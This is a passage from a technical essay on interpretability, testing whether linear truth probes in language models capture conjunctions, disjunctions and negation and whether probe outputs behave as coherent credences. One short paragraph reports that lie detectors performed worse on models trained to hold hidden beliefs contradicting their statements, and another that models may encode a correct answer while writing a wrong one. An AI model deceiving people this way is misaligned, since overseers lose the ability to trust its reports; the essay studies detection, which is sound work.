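The contradicted hypotheses moved in the opposite direction, so the effect of a false statement depends on how it is related to the statement that follows. This is evidence that models use earlier statements to judge related ones, but it can't rule out that a false statement also makes everything after it look less true, the kind of general effect that Ravfogel and colleagues describe. The scoring method would hide such an effect. Schouten and colleagues wrote each hypothesis in two versions, one ending in "correct" and one in "incorrect",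 and combined the probe's two outputs as CCS does, by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If a false premise lowers both outputs by 0.2, the changes cancel and the average stays the same.

### Telling context from logical combination

The two explanations predict different results when the connecting word changes. Suppose a researcher changes the first part from true to false inside the model:

| Prompt | If the model combines the parts logically | If the first part is only context |
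|---|---|---|
| "And", both parts true | changes to false | less true |
| "Or", both parts true | stays true | less true, by the same amount as with "and" |
| "And", only the first part true | stays false | even less true |
| "Either … or … but not both", both parts true | changes from false to true | less true |
| Two separate sentences, with a question about the second only | stays true | less true |

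Exclusive "or" gives the clearest test, because making one of two true parts false should make the whole statement true. A general loss of trust can't have this effect. The test is informative only if the model answers exclusive "or" questions correctly, and smaller models may not.

The last row measures the context effect by itself. If making the Paris claim false lowers the log-odds of TRUE by 5 when the question is about the conjunction, but by only 0.5 when it is about Dortmund alone, context explains little of the result. If the two drops are about the same size, context may explain all of it.

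Comparing the two orders of the parts is less conclusive. The first part can influence how the model processes the second but not the reverse, while "and" and "or" treat both parts alike, so a difference between the orders could come from that influence. But a model can also be sensitive to order for other reasons. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found strong order effects in how models handle disjunctions that repeat an option, and traced them to attention heads that copy earlier text patterns.

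Another experiment could show how the first part affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on a true conjunction and saves the activations at every token of the second part. They then make the first part false and run the model again, replacing the second part's activations with the saved ones at every layer. The final token can still draw on the first part directly, but the second part's activations don't reflect the change.

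If the answer still changes to FALSE, the first part does not affect the answer by changing how the model represents the second part. A general signal that the text is unreliable could still reach the final token directly, so the comparison between "and" and "or" is still needed. If the answer stays TRUE, the result is ambiguous, because the model may combine the two truth values at "Germany", before the full stop.

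## Whether the compound's truth direction is a linear function of its parts

A model that uses the truth of both parts could still represent the whole statement in different ways. Its activation for "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" might be a plain sum, with one contribution from each part, or it might include something that appears only when both parts are true. Asking whether the representation is linear can mean any of three things:

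| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Is the truth direction for compounds parallel to the one for atomic statements? | Cosine similarity between the two directions |
| Is the truth direction for compounds a weighted sum of the directions for the two parts? | Average activation in each truth cell |
| Can a linear map predict a compound's activation from those of its parts, each read as a separate sentence? | Prediction error on new statements |

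Whether a compound's truth is linear in its parts and whether its truth direction matches the atomic one can have different answers. Suppose each part shifts the compound's activation by the same distance, the two shifts are at right angles, and atomic statements use the first part's direction. The compound's truth direction is then the diagonal between the two shifts, which is a weighted sum of them, but its cosine with the atomic direction is only 0.71. Suppose instead that the model writes a single number along the atomic direction, 1 for a true conjunction and −1 for a false one. The cosine is then 1, but no linear map from the parts' truth values gives the right number for all four combinations, because the effect of one part's truth depends on whether the other part is true.

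### Measuring the interaction

Let h(TT) be the average activation of conjunctions with two true parts, and so on for the other cells. Three vectors summarise how the averages differ:

first effect = ½ [h(TT) − h(FT)] + ½ [h(TF) − h(FF)]

second effect = ½ [h(TT) − h(TF)] + ½ [h(FT) − h(FF)]

interaction = h(TT) − h(TF) − h(FT) + h(FF)

The interaction is the shift from making the first part true when the second is true, minus the same shift when the second is false. If the four cells are equally common, the mass-mean truth direction for conjunctions is

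θ = ⅔ (first effect + second effect) + ⅓ interaction

For disjunctions, the last term has a minus sign. If the interaction is zero, the truth direction is a weighted sum of the two effects. In the published city conjunctions, where both parts are true (TT) in half the sentences, the weights are 0.59 and 0.41, so the interaction counts for more.

A linear probe can classify every conjunction correctly whether or not there is an interaction. Here are two imaginary models whose activations have only two numbers:

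| Cell | Model A | Sum of A's numbers | Model B | B's second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT | (3, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| TF | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| FT | (1, 2) | 3 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| FF | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

In model A, making the first part true always adds (2, 0) to the activation, and making the second part true always adds (1, 2). The interaction is (3 − 2 − 1 + 0, 2 − 0 − 2 + 0) = (0, 0), so no term in the activation depends on the combination of the two parts. A probe can still classify every cell correctly by adding the activation's two numbers and labeling a conjunction true when the sum is above 4.

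Model B's first number is the count of true parts, and its second is 1 if the conjunction is true and 0 if it is false. Its interaction is (2 − 1 − 1 + 0, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0) = (0, 1). A probe on the second number is also right in every cell, so both models' probes have an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1. Only the cell averages distinguish the two models.

In a real model, sampling noise alone would produce a nonzero interaction vector. If each of an activation's 4,096 numbers varies within a truth cell with standard deviation s, the interaction estimated from the 1,500 published city conjunctions would be about 8s long even if the true one were zero. Researchers can avoid this problem by splitting the sentences in half, estimating the interaction in each half, and taking the dot product of the two estimates, which averages zero if there is no real interaction.

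No one seems to have published cell averages for "and" or "or" statements in current language models, so whether their interaction is zero is still an open question. The published conjunctions fill all four cells, so researchers could measure this with existing sentences.

### What a cosine between truth directions would show

Published cosine similarities between atomic and compound truth directions are also hard to find. Most published comparisons are between other directions. Poulis and colleagues compared the directions for one task across layers, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared an "is true" direction with an "is false" one.

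A plain cosine would also be hard to interpret. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on several kinds of truth, including definitions, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. Across pairs of data sets, the cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variance in how well one transferred to the other's data. A weighted version explained 98%:

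cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂ / √((w₁ᵀ Σ w₁)(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Weighting by Σ matters because each activation had 8,192 numbers, but the activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. The probes' components along the other dimensions can change the plain cosine a lot while hardly affecting any score.

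For example, suppose an activation has two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a plain cosine of −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But the second component barely varies, so probes using these directions give nearly the same scores, and their weighted cosine is 0.995.

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If w₂ is a nearly perfect probe for those statements, a high correlation with its scores is nearly equivalent to good transfer. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) shows that, across ten truthfulness data sets, a grid of weighted cosines matches the grid of transfer scores almost entry for entry. For compounds, the weighted cosine would therefore add little to the existing transfer results. Bao and colleagues found transfer to both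 "and" and "or" in Mistral-7B-v0.1 and the Llama models, so some alignment of this kind is likely in both families.

An intermediate cosine could also arise if a probe trained on conjunctions combines a general truth direction with one specific to compounds. Ying and colleagues found directions that work for every kind of truth they tested. After removing the most general ones, they still found directions that worked for one kind of truth and did little better than chance on the others. The general direction need not be the one that drives the model's answer. Shifting activations along the specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while shifting them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

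### Predicting the whole from the parts

The closest published test of a linear map comes from a much older kind of network. Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, trained a recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time, to play a communication game. An encoder received a scene of up to 20 objects, some marked as targets, and produced a message of 64 numbers. A decoder received the message and the unmarked scene, and was trained to pick out the targets. The training data contained no human language.

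To find out what a message meant, Andreas and Klein gave it to the decoder with other scenes and recorded which objects the decoder picked. They did the same for human descriptions with known logical forms, such as "all green objects that are not a triangle". They treated a message and a description as having the same meaning if both picked the same objects in every sampled scene.

They then fitted a matrix N to turn the message f for a description into the message f′ for its negation, minimising the total of ‖Nf − f′‖². For conjunctions, they fitted a matrix M to turn two messages f and f′ into the message f″ for "both", minimising the total of ‖Mf + Mf′ − f″‖². They fitted another matrix for disjunctions in the same way. The table shows how often the decoder's response to the resulting messages agreed with logic on new examples. The baseline assumes that a message picks out only exact copies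 of the original targets.

| Operation | Single objects | Whole scenes | All sampled scenes | Baseline, single objects | Baseline, all sampled scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 97% | 81% | 45% | 50% | 3% |
| Disjunction | 92% | 54% | 19% | 58% | 1% |
| Conjunction | 90% | 56% | 37% | 81% | 1% |

Negation is close to linear. For conjunction, the matrix scores 90% on single objects, not far above the baseline of 81%, but it does far better than the baseline across whole scenes. Andreas and Klein conclude that the network's counterparts of "and" and "or" are "not everywhere well approximated as linear".

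Some error was inevitable if each meaning has only one vector. "Green and green" means "green", so an exact rule would need Mf + Mf = f for every message vector f, which means M must halve each vector. The same is true of "or", so "green and square" and "green or square" would both be represented by the average of the two messages' vectors, although they mean different things. The real network can use several vectors for one meaning, which leaves some room for a better fit. The decoder is also non-linear, so it may supply the threshold that a sum of messages lacks.

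*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) applies a related test to an encoder trained to represent logical structure. The test subtracts the sum of two reasoning steps' vectors from the vector for the combined steps, then checks whether the difference points the same way in every example. The results suggest that it largely does, so the combined vector is roughly the sum plus a shared shift. On "and" statements, this test could miss an interaction between the parts. If the shared shift had length 10 and the interaction added or subtracted a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, every difference would still have a cosine of 0.995 with the shared shift.

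A linear map fitted to a language model's activations could mislead in a similar way. Most of the variation between two conjunctions about cities probably comes from which cities they mention, so a map could explain nearly all of it and still get the effect of truth wrong. Researchers should therefore check whether the map's errors differ systematically between the four combinations of true and false parts.

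### Exclusive "or" between unrelated features

Even a clear interaction in a language model would not establish that the model computes the truth of conjunctions. One of the two researchers who built the city data sets showed why with an experiment he reported on a forum. He put "Alice:" in front of half the city statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B to detect whether a statement begins with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both (an exclusive "or").

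A model has no obvious use for the exclusive "or" of "Alice" and "not", and he expected the probes to fail. They were almost perfect on new statements. They were also almost perfect on random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". When he shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but their accuracy on the exclusive "or" was no higher than 75%. A probe can reach 75% just by detecting whether at least one of the two words is present, so the higher accuracy on the original model must come from something the model learned in training.

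No sum of two features can separate the true cases of an exclusive "or" from the false ones, so these probes must be using an interaction between the features. If a model linearly represents a, b and their product ab, with true as 1 and false as −1, then a linear probe can read any truth function of a and b exactly. For example, "and" is −1/2 + a/2 + b/2 + ab/2. A probe could therefore return the exact truth value of a conjunction even if the model had never used the connecting word to compute it.

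Nobody in the discussion was sure why models represent such combinations. One reply suggests interference as the cause. If the same attention heads help to compute two features, each feature is represented slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can add up these small differences. Another reply reports a simulation with random networks, in which the exclusive "or" was readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. A third suggests that models compute many combinations early on because later layers might use some of them.

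These interactions seem to be weak. In Llama-2-13B, "Alice" and "not" lay along the third and first main directions of variation, while their exclusive "or" appeared only from about the sixth onwards. Researchers could compare an interaction in compounds with the same interaction in "Paris is in France. Dortmund is in Germany.", which has no "and". If it is just as large there, it is probably a side effect.

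Changing the connecting word would be a stronger test. Suppose the model stores the truth of the whole compound as +g or −g, where g is a vector. The interaction should then be 2g for "and" statements and −2g for "or" statements. A side effect of processing two facts would have no particular reason to reverse when "and" becomes "or", so if the interaction does reverse, the model has very likely combined the parts according to the connecting word.

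### The interaction researchers have already measured

For "not", there is already good evidence of an interaction. In the formula of Bürger and colleagues, h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P, τ stands for the truth of the statement and p for whether it is affirmative (+1) or negated (−1). Let a be the truth of the claim without its "not". The statement "Paris is not in France" is false, but the claim inside it is true, so τ = −1, p = −1 and a = 1. In general, τ = a·p, and the formula becomes

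h ≈ μ + a·t_P + a·p·t_G

The polarity-sensitive direction t_P represents the truth of the inner claim, and the general truth direction t_G represents the interaction between that truth and the presence of "not". Poulis and colleagues found that t_P dominates in early layers and t_G in later ones, which fits a model that first computes the truth of the inner claim and then applies the "not". However, the early layers could be detecting association instead of truth.

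This is consistent with Andreas and Klein's result that negation is nearly linear. They fitted a matrix for negation alone, and turning a into −a is linear. Here, a single direction must work for statements with and without "not", so it has to track the product of a and p.

The evidence from "not" doesn't settle the question for "and". If a representation is additive, no single linear probe can work on both affirmative and negated statements, so the success of such probes is evidence of an interaction. But a probe for conjunctions can succeed without an interaction, as in model A. The interventions of Li and colleagues don't settle the question either, because changing one part can change the answer in an additive model too.

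### "And" as a linear operation on products

Whether "and" counts as linear depends on how the representation combines the parts. Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, writes true as the vector (1, 0) and false as (0, 1). The tensor product of two such vectors consists of every number in one multiplied by every number in the other, which gives each truth cell its own position:

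| Cell | Tensor product | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| TT | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| TF | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| FT | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| FF | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 2) |

A fixed matrix with rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1) computes "and" from the tensor product of the parts' truth vectors. It maps TT to (1, 0), which is true, and every other combination to (0, 1), which is false. The matrix for "or" has rows (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). No matrix computes either word from the sum of the vectors. One true part and one false part add up to (1, 1), which is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so a linear map that sends those two to true and false must send (1, 1) halfway between true and false.

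The tensor product makes "and" linear by multiplying the truth values first. A model that worked this way would still need a non-linear step to form the products, and the number of products doubles with each added part, reaching 1,024 for a statement with ten parts. The result shows that a linear rule for "and" is possible, but it is not evidence that language models use one.

Quigley also distinguishes an exact readout, in which a linear map returns the truth value, from linear separability, in which true cases only have to score above a threshold and false ones below it. Model A's conjunctions are separable but have no exact readout. Quigley proves a general version using four people, one for each combination of writing or not and being published or not. In the smallest space that allows an exact readout of both facts, the four vectors form a parallelogram, so their interaction is zero.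 As a result, "writes and is published" has no exact linear readout, but multiplying the readouts of the two facts gives its truth value.

These theorems assume a finite set of things with known truth values and one fixed linear map for each property. Quigley tested exact readout on GloVe and word2vec, two older methods that give each word a single vector, with properties such as belonging to a category of nouns. Probes for these properties had a median AUROC of about 0.95, but no property had an exact readout. The median error ranged from 0.51 to 0.89 across the four combinations of word list and vectors, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than a constant. A probe can therefore rank words almost perfectly even when the property is far from having an exact linear representation. The experiments did not include compound sentences or activations from language models.

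### Whether generalising to new combinations requires a sum

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that if probes for several binary concepts generalise to new combinations in a certain strong sense, the representations must be additive. Each must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the shifts for different concepts must be at right angles. For a compound statement, the concepts would be the truth of each part.

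The proof assumes that the model stays fixed, the probes are linear, and training uses gradient descent with logistic loss, which on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin. It also assumes that probes can be trained on any permitted selection of truth-value combinations, which for two parts means any three of the four, and still classify the remaining combinations correctly. Finally, the probes must give every input the same probabilities whichever selection they were trained on.

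These conditions can fail when the activation also stores the truth of the conjunction. For example, the activation could be (a, b, c), where a and b are the truth values of the parts and c is that of the conjunction, each +1 or −1. In TT, FT and FF, the first part is true exactly when the conjunction is, so a maximum-margin probe trained on these cases to detect the first part's truth computes a + c. In TF, its output is 1 − 1 = 0, which doesn't classify the first part as either true or false.

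If the model stores c at half strength, as +0.5 or −0.5, the probe computes a + c/2. It then scores TF at 0.75 and TT at 1.25 and classifies both correctly, but training it on different cells would still give different probabilities. The theorem is about reading the parts reliably in new combinations. It doesn't imply that a model must represent the conjunction as a sum to classify it correctly. A model could represent the parts additively in one layer and store their conjunction in a later one.

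Uselis and colleagues tested image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on concepts such as shape, size and colour. Sums of one vector per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the part of the representation that the probes used, compared with 12% to 42% for the random baseline. Models with a better additive fit also did better on new combinations, though this correlation can't establish that additivity was the cause. Shifts for different concepts had an average similarity of about 0.1, where 0 means a right angle, compared with 0.32 in a model with random weights.

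Language models may differ, because "and" gives them a reason to combine two truth values, and there is no similar reason to combine shape and colour. Researchers could test this directly with the city conjunctions by training a probe for the truth of the first part on TT, FT and FF, then checking whether it scores TF sentences as high as TT sentences. The average scores should be equal if the representation is additive and the two parts' shifts are at right angles, but much lower for TF if the model strongly stores the conjunction.

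## What this implies for reading credences from activations

A truth probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, which might be read as the model's credence, or degree of belief, so that 0.7 would mean 70% confidence. We can test this reading with "and" and "or" statements, because credences in two claims limit which credences in their combination are reasonable.

### Credence is not truth-functional

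The truth values of the parts fix the truth value of a conjunction, but credences in the parts don't fix the credence in the whole. Suppose a parcel is certain to arrive. Its recipient thinks there is a 40% chance that it comes before Wednesday, 20% that it comes on Wednesday morning, 10% on Wednesday afternoon and 30% on a later day. The recipient's credence in "The parcel will arrive by the end of Wednesday" is then 0.7. The table pairs this statement with three others, each with a credence of 0.6:

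| Second statement | Credence in both | Credence in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel will arrive by noon on Wednesday | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| It will rain in Lisbon on Friday | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| The parcel will arrive on Wednesday or later | 0.3 | 1 |

Arriving by noon on Wednesday implies arriving by the end of the day, so both statements are true whenever the noon statement is. Rain in Lisbon is independent of when the parcel arrives, so the credence that both statements are true is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. At least one of "by the end of Wednesday" and "on Wednesday or later" must be true, and both are true only if the parcel arrives on Wednesday, which has a credence of 0.3.

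Suppose two statements have credences of 0.7 and 0.6, and let x be the credence that both are true. The credence is then 0.7 − x that only the first is true, 0.6 − x that only the second is true, and x − 0.3 that neither is true. None of these can be negative, so x must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. The credence that at least one is true is 1.3 − x, so it must lie between 0.7 and 1.

For credences p and q, the allowed range is as wide as the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q. With credences of 0.99 and 0.98, the range is only 0.01 wide, so credences near certainty behave almost like truth values. Researchers therefore need facts the model is unsure about to learn whether a probe tracks degrees of belief, and statements about large cities are a poor source of them.

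A probe that averages the parts and ignores the connecting word would return about 0.65 for the conjunction, the disjunction and every pair in the table. That is too high for any conjunction of these parts, which can't exceed 0.6, and too low for any disjunction, which must be at least 0.7.

### Three tests of coherence

A set of credences is coherent if it agrees with the laws of probability. The tests for "and" and "or" follow from the four truth cells. The probability of A is P(TT) + P(TF), and that of B is P(TT) + P(FT). The conjunction has probability P(TT), and the disjunction P(TT) + P(TF) + P(FT). Since no cell has a negative probability:

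1. P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B).
2. P(A or B) is at least P(A) and at least P(B).
3. P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B), because both sides count TT twice and TF and FT once.

If four outputs between 0 and 1 pass all three tests, some set of probabilities for the four cells produces them. The sum rule alone does not guarantee this. The averaging probe passes it, since 0.65 + 0.65 = 0.7 + 0.6, but fails the other two tests whenever the parts have different outputs.

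Incoherent credences can also lead someone to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone treats the averaging probe's outputs as fair prices. They pay 65 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A and B are both true, and they sell a ticket worth $1 if B is true for 60 cents, which leaves them down 5 cents. If both statements are true, the two payouts cancel, and if B is false, neither ticket pays, so the loss stays at 5 cents. If only B is true, they lose another dollar.

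The tests need no truth labels, and researchers could run some of them on published sentences. The city conjunctions suit the first test. In disjunctions such as the one placing Malacca in Malaysia or Vietnam, the parts can't both be true, so the output for the disjunction should equal the sum of the outputs for the parts.

A probe can also pass the tests by applying a formula. Suppose it multiplies its outputs for the parts, p and q, to get the conjunction, and uses p + q − pq for the disjunction. Every pair passes when tested on its own. But "Cusco is in Peru" implies "Cusco is in South America", so the conjunction of the two should get the same output as "Cusco is in Peru". If the outputs for the parts are 0.6 and 0.7, multiplying gives 0.42 instead of 0.6. Adding pairs in which one statement implies the other is therefore useful.

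### How rescaling affects coherence

Let A and B have outputs of 0.7 and 0.6, and let their conjunction have 0.4 and their disjunction 0.9. These outputs are coherent. Now double every score before σ turns it into a probability:

| Statement | Original output | Output after doubling the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.845 |
| B | 0.600 | 0.692 |
| A and B | 0.400 | 0.308 |
| A or B | 0.900 | 0.988 |

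Doubling leaves the order of the statements unchanged, so AUROC stays the same. The results of the first two tests also stay the same, because those tests only check which of two outputs is larger. But the parts now add up to about 1.54 and the compounds to about 1.30, so the outputs break the sum rule. Halving the new scores would remove the violation.

The scale of a probe's scores often has little to do with how confident the model is. In mass-mean probing, the scale depends on the distance between the average true and false activations. When a logistic regression probe can perfectly separate true statements from false ones, its weights keep growing until training stops or a penalty on large weights limits them. A violation of the sum rule may therefore come from the scale alone, and researchers should check whether rescaling all the scores by the same factor removes it.

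Changing only the compounds' scores can affect all three tests. Adding 1 to the score of every conjunction raises the output of 0.40 in the example to 0.64, above the output for B, but leaves the AUROC among conjunctions the same. The stock opening of the published conjunctions could cause such a shift.

Similar shifts occur in practice. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain statements to statements in a chat format. The probe's direction still separated true statements from false ones, but the offset had changed, so the paper reports gaps between scores instead of absolute outputs. If a probe's scores for conjunctions are all too high by about the same amount, its offset is the likely cause.

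### Calibration and coherence

A probe is calibrated if its outputs match frequencies, so that about 70% of the statements it gives 0.7 are true. Researchers can calibrate a probe by fitting the scale and offset of its scores on labelled statements. But calibrating it on atomic statements gives little evidence that it is calibrated on compounds, whose scores may have a different offset.

Calibrating the probe on both kinds of statement still wouldn't guarantee coherence, because calibration constrains averages over many statements, not how the outputs for related statements fit together. For example, a probe could give 1 to every true atomic statement, 0 to every false one and 0.5 to every conjunction. If half of the conjunctions in a set are true, this probe is perfectly calibrated on both kinds of statement. But it is incoherent on every conjunction, because its outputs for the parts require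 1 when both parts are true and 0 otherwise.

Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration either. A probe that assigned probability 1 to every statement that is true in a consistent novel, and 0 to every statement that is false in it, would pass every coherence test but could be badly wrong about the real world.

### The argument from incoherence

If a probe fails these tests, there is a simple argument that it doesn't read the model's credences:

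1. If a model has credences, they obey the laws of probability at least roughly.
2. If a probe reads a model's credences, its outputs are close to them.
3. This probe's outputs for compounds break the laws of probability by a wide margin.
4. Therefore, this probe does not read credences of the model.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the best support for premise 1. It proposes four requirements for calling something inside a language model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model in producing its output. The coherence requirement explicitly covers compound statements. If a method measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author", it should also measure belief in the two joined by "and", and give the same result in either order.

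One of their reasons is that theories of rational belief require coherence, and a belief-like representation should at least roughly fit those theories if it is to help explain a model's success. A second, practical reason is that if two ways of expressing the same claim get very different outputs, it is unclear what the model believes about it.

Premise 2 may look true by definition, but researchers often make the stronger assumption that a probe's accurate probabilities are the model's credences. Levinstein and Herrmann had already argued against this assumption in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They imagine someone who forecasts stock prices very well by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's predictions, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle buys stocks according to his own predictions.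 A probe is like the forecaster because training rewards the probe's accuracy, not the model's.

Passing the coherence tests doesn't show that the model computes the probabilities a probe reads out. A probe trained on labelled "and" and "or" statements could itself learn to combine the parts' truth values into coherent probabilities. Training the probe only on atomic statements, then testing it on compound ones, reduces this risk.

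Levinstein and Herrmann also found that probes often fail on "not". Their small neural network probes, trained on LLaMA 30b, classified about 82% of simple scientific statements correctly but only about 37% to 41% of negated ones. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%. Bao and colleagues suggest that generalization depends more on the language model than on the probe.

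*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. The paper tested four detectors, two of them activation probes. All four worked better on more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. But the detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say.

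### How incoherent probe outputs are

Premise 3 needs evidence for each probe, and no one seems to have published the three tests for a truth probe on "and" and "or" statements. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad ran the closest experiment. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about cities, medical treatments and word definitions. Their probes classified each statement as true, false or neither, with "neither" covering statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. They calibrated the probes' outputs on separate statements.

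For each pair of statements x and P, they probed x, P and the sentence "Given x, P", and got nine probabilities. In the logic they use, "Given x, P" is true only if P is true and x is not false, so it can't be more likely to be true than P is. This condition closely resembles the test that a conjunction is no more probable than either of its parts. Their definition of coherence includes this condition and three others.

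No more than 0.21% of the pairs met all four conditions exactly for any combination of model and subject. But exact coherence is a strict standard, because a discrepancy of 0.001 counts as failure. Dies and colleagues therefore measured how far each pair's probabilities were from the nearest coherent set. The median distance, as a root mean square over the nine probabilities, was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medical treatments and 0.062 for word definitions.

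Dies and colleagues call the outputs approximately coherent, but averaging over nine probabilities makes individual violations look smaller. Suppose a pair breaks only the condition that "Given x, P" is at most as probable as P, and the correction doesn't push any probability below 0. An adjustment of 0.015 then corresponds to a violation of about 0.05, which could easily be measurement error. An adjustment of 0.062 corresponds to a violation of about 0.21, which would matter to anyone relying on the outputs as credences.

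A probe trained on sentences of the form "x and P" estimated the probability of each combination of truth values. Reversing the two statements changed the estimates, which conflicts with Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that order make no difference.

### Incoherent people still have beliefs

People also break the laws of probability, and no one concludes from this that they have no beliefs. The best-known example is the Linda problem, which *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reprints. Participants read that Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The right answer is a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) notes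 that participants frequently rate the conjunction as more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

This is a good objection to a version of premise 1 that demands perfect coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein instead treat coherence as a matter of degree, and say that people are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful. The argument then depends on how large and widespread the violations are.

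The averaging probe would fail even this relaxed standard. If it outputs 0.99 for "Paris is in France" and 0.01 for "Dortmund is in Japan", it gives their conjunction 0.5. People who get the Linda problem wrong are misled by a description that fits a feminist much better than a bank teller. But someone who was sure that Dortmund is not in Japan and still gave the conjunction a 50% chance would seem not to understand "and".

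### When the model itself is incoherent

An incoherent output may also come from an accurate probe on an incoherent model. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same two possibilities for the confidence that models report. Either the underlying beliefs break the laws of probability, or the measurement distorts them. If the beliefs break those laws, premise 1 is false and the argument fails.

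Tests of models' stated probabilities show that this is a real possibility, although the results vary a lot by law and by model. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models from Google, Mistral and Anthropic on 50 conjunction items. The models rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts in 0% to 10% of cases. But in a test where evidence for or against an outcome grew stronger step by step, their stated probabilities moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases.

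The low rate for conjunctions may partly reflect familiarity with the fallacy. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. The task was to choose between a person having an occupation and the same person having that occupation and belonging to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original task and wrongly in all 500 runs of an edited version, where it gave the right answer an average probability of less than 3%. A model that applied the rule generally should not fail when the task is edited.

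Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, provide figures for disjunctions. They compared Jev with the language model Qwen3.8-27B on 160 texts, each of which had exactly one of three possible labels. Since two labels can't both be right, the probability of "X or Y" should equal the sum of the separate probabilities. For Qwen, the figures below use the probability of "yes" as the next word:

| Check | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
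|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the three labels' separate probabilities | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Average of P(X or Y) − P(X) − P(Y) | 0 | −0.137 | −0.041 |
| Average size of that gap, ignoring its sign | 0 | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| Cases where a label was more probable than a claim it implies, by over 0.05 | 0% | 8.4% | 14.5% |

The claims in the last row include disjunctions, such as "X or Y" for the label X, and negations, such as "not Z". Both systems usually followed the order that logic requires but missed the exact sums. A probe whose scores have the wrong scale would show the same pattern, so failing the sum rule is, on its own, a weak reason to reject a probe.

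Li, He and Li also found that the result depends on how they obtained the probabilities. They asked whether the label was X, and separately whether it was not X. The two probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. When they used Qwen's next-word probabilities, the sum was too low by 0.264 on average. When they asked the same model to write its probabilities down, the sum was too high by 0.054. The two methods can't both be measuring the same credences accurately, so at least part of the incoherence comes from the method.

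Probes can be compared in the same way. If two kinds of probe on the same activations break the laws in different ways, at least some of the violations come from the probes. Dies and colleagues found larger departures from coherence with mass-mean probes than with their main probe, while a support vector machine gave results broadly similar to the main probe's. This suggests that some of the incoherence in the mass-mean outputs comes from the probe, not the model, as one would expect, since mass-mean probing was not designed to give calibrated probabilities for three classes.

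Other studies find that incoherence also depends on the questions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event is its average probability over the possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the models. Violations persisted on particular questions, and these persistent violations were a sign that the model's answer was wrong. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts of stock returns. This profit grew when the events had richer logical relationships, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold.

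The most direct way to tell whether the probe is faulty or the model is incoherent is to compare the probe's outputs with the model's answers on the same statements. If the answers follow the rule for "and" in 95% of pairs and the probe's outputs follow it in 40%, the probe is probably not reading whatever produces the answers. If both fail on the same pairs, the incoherence more likely comes from the model.

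Even this comparison assumes that a model's answers express the same credences that a probe is meant to measure. *Not One Belief* (2026) collects reasons to doubt this. Miao and Ungar found that the direction of a probe for accuracy was nearly orthogonal to the direction for the model's stated confidence. Orgad and colleagues found that a model may encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one. If a model has several signals that each resemble confidence, the probe and the answers could disagree because they reflect different signals, and the model may have no single set of credences.

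### Truth without degrees

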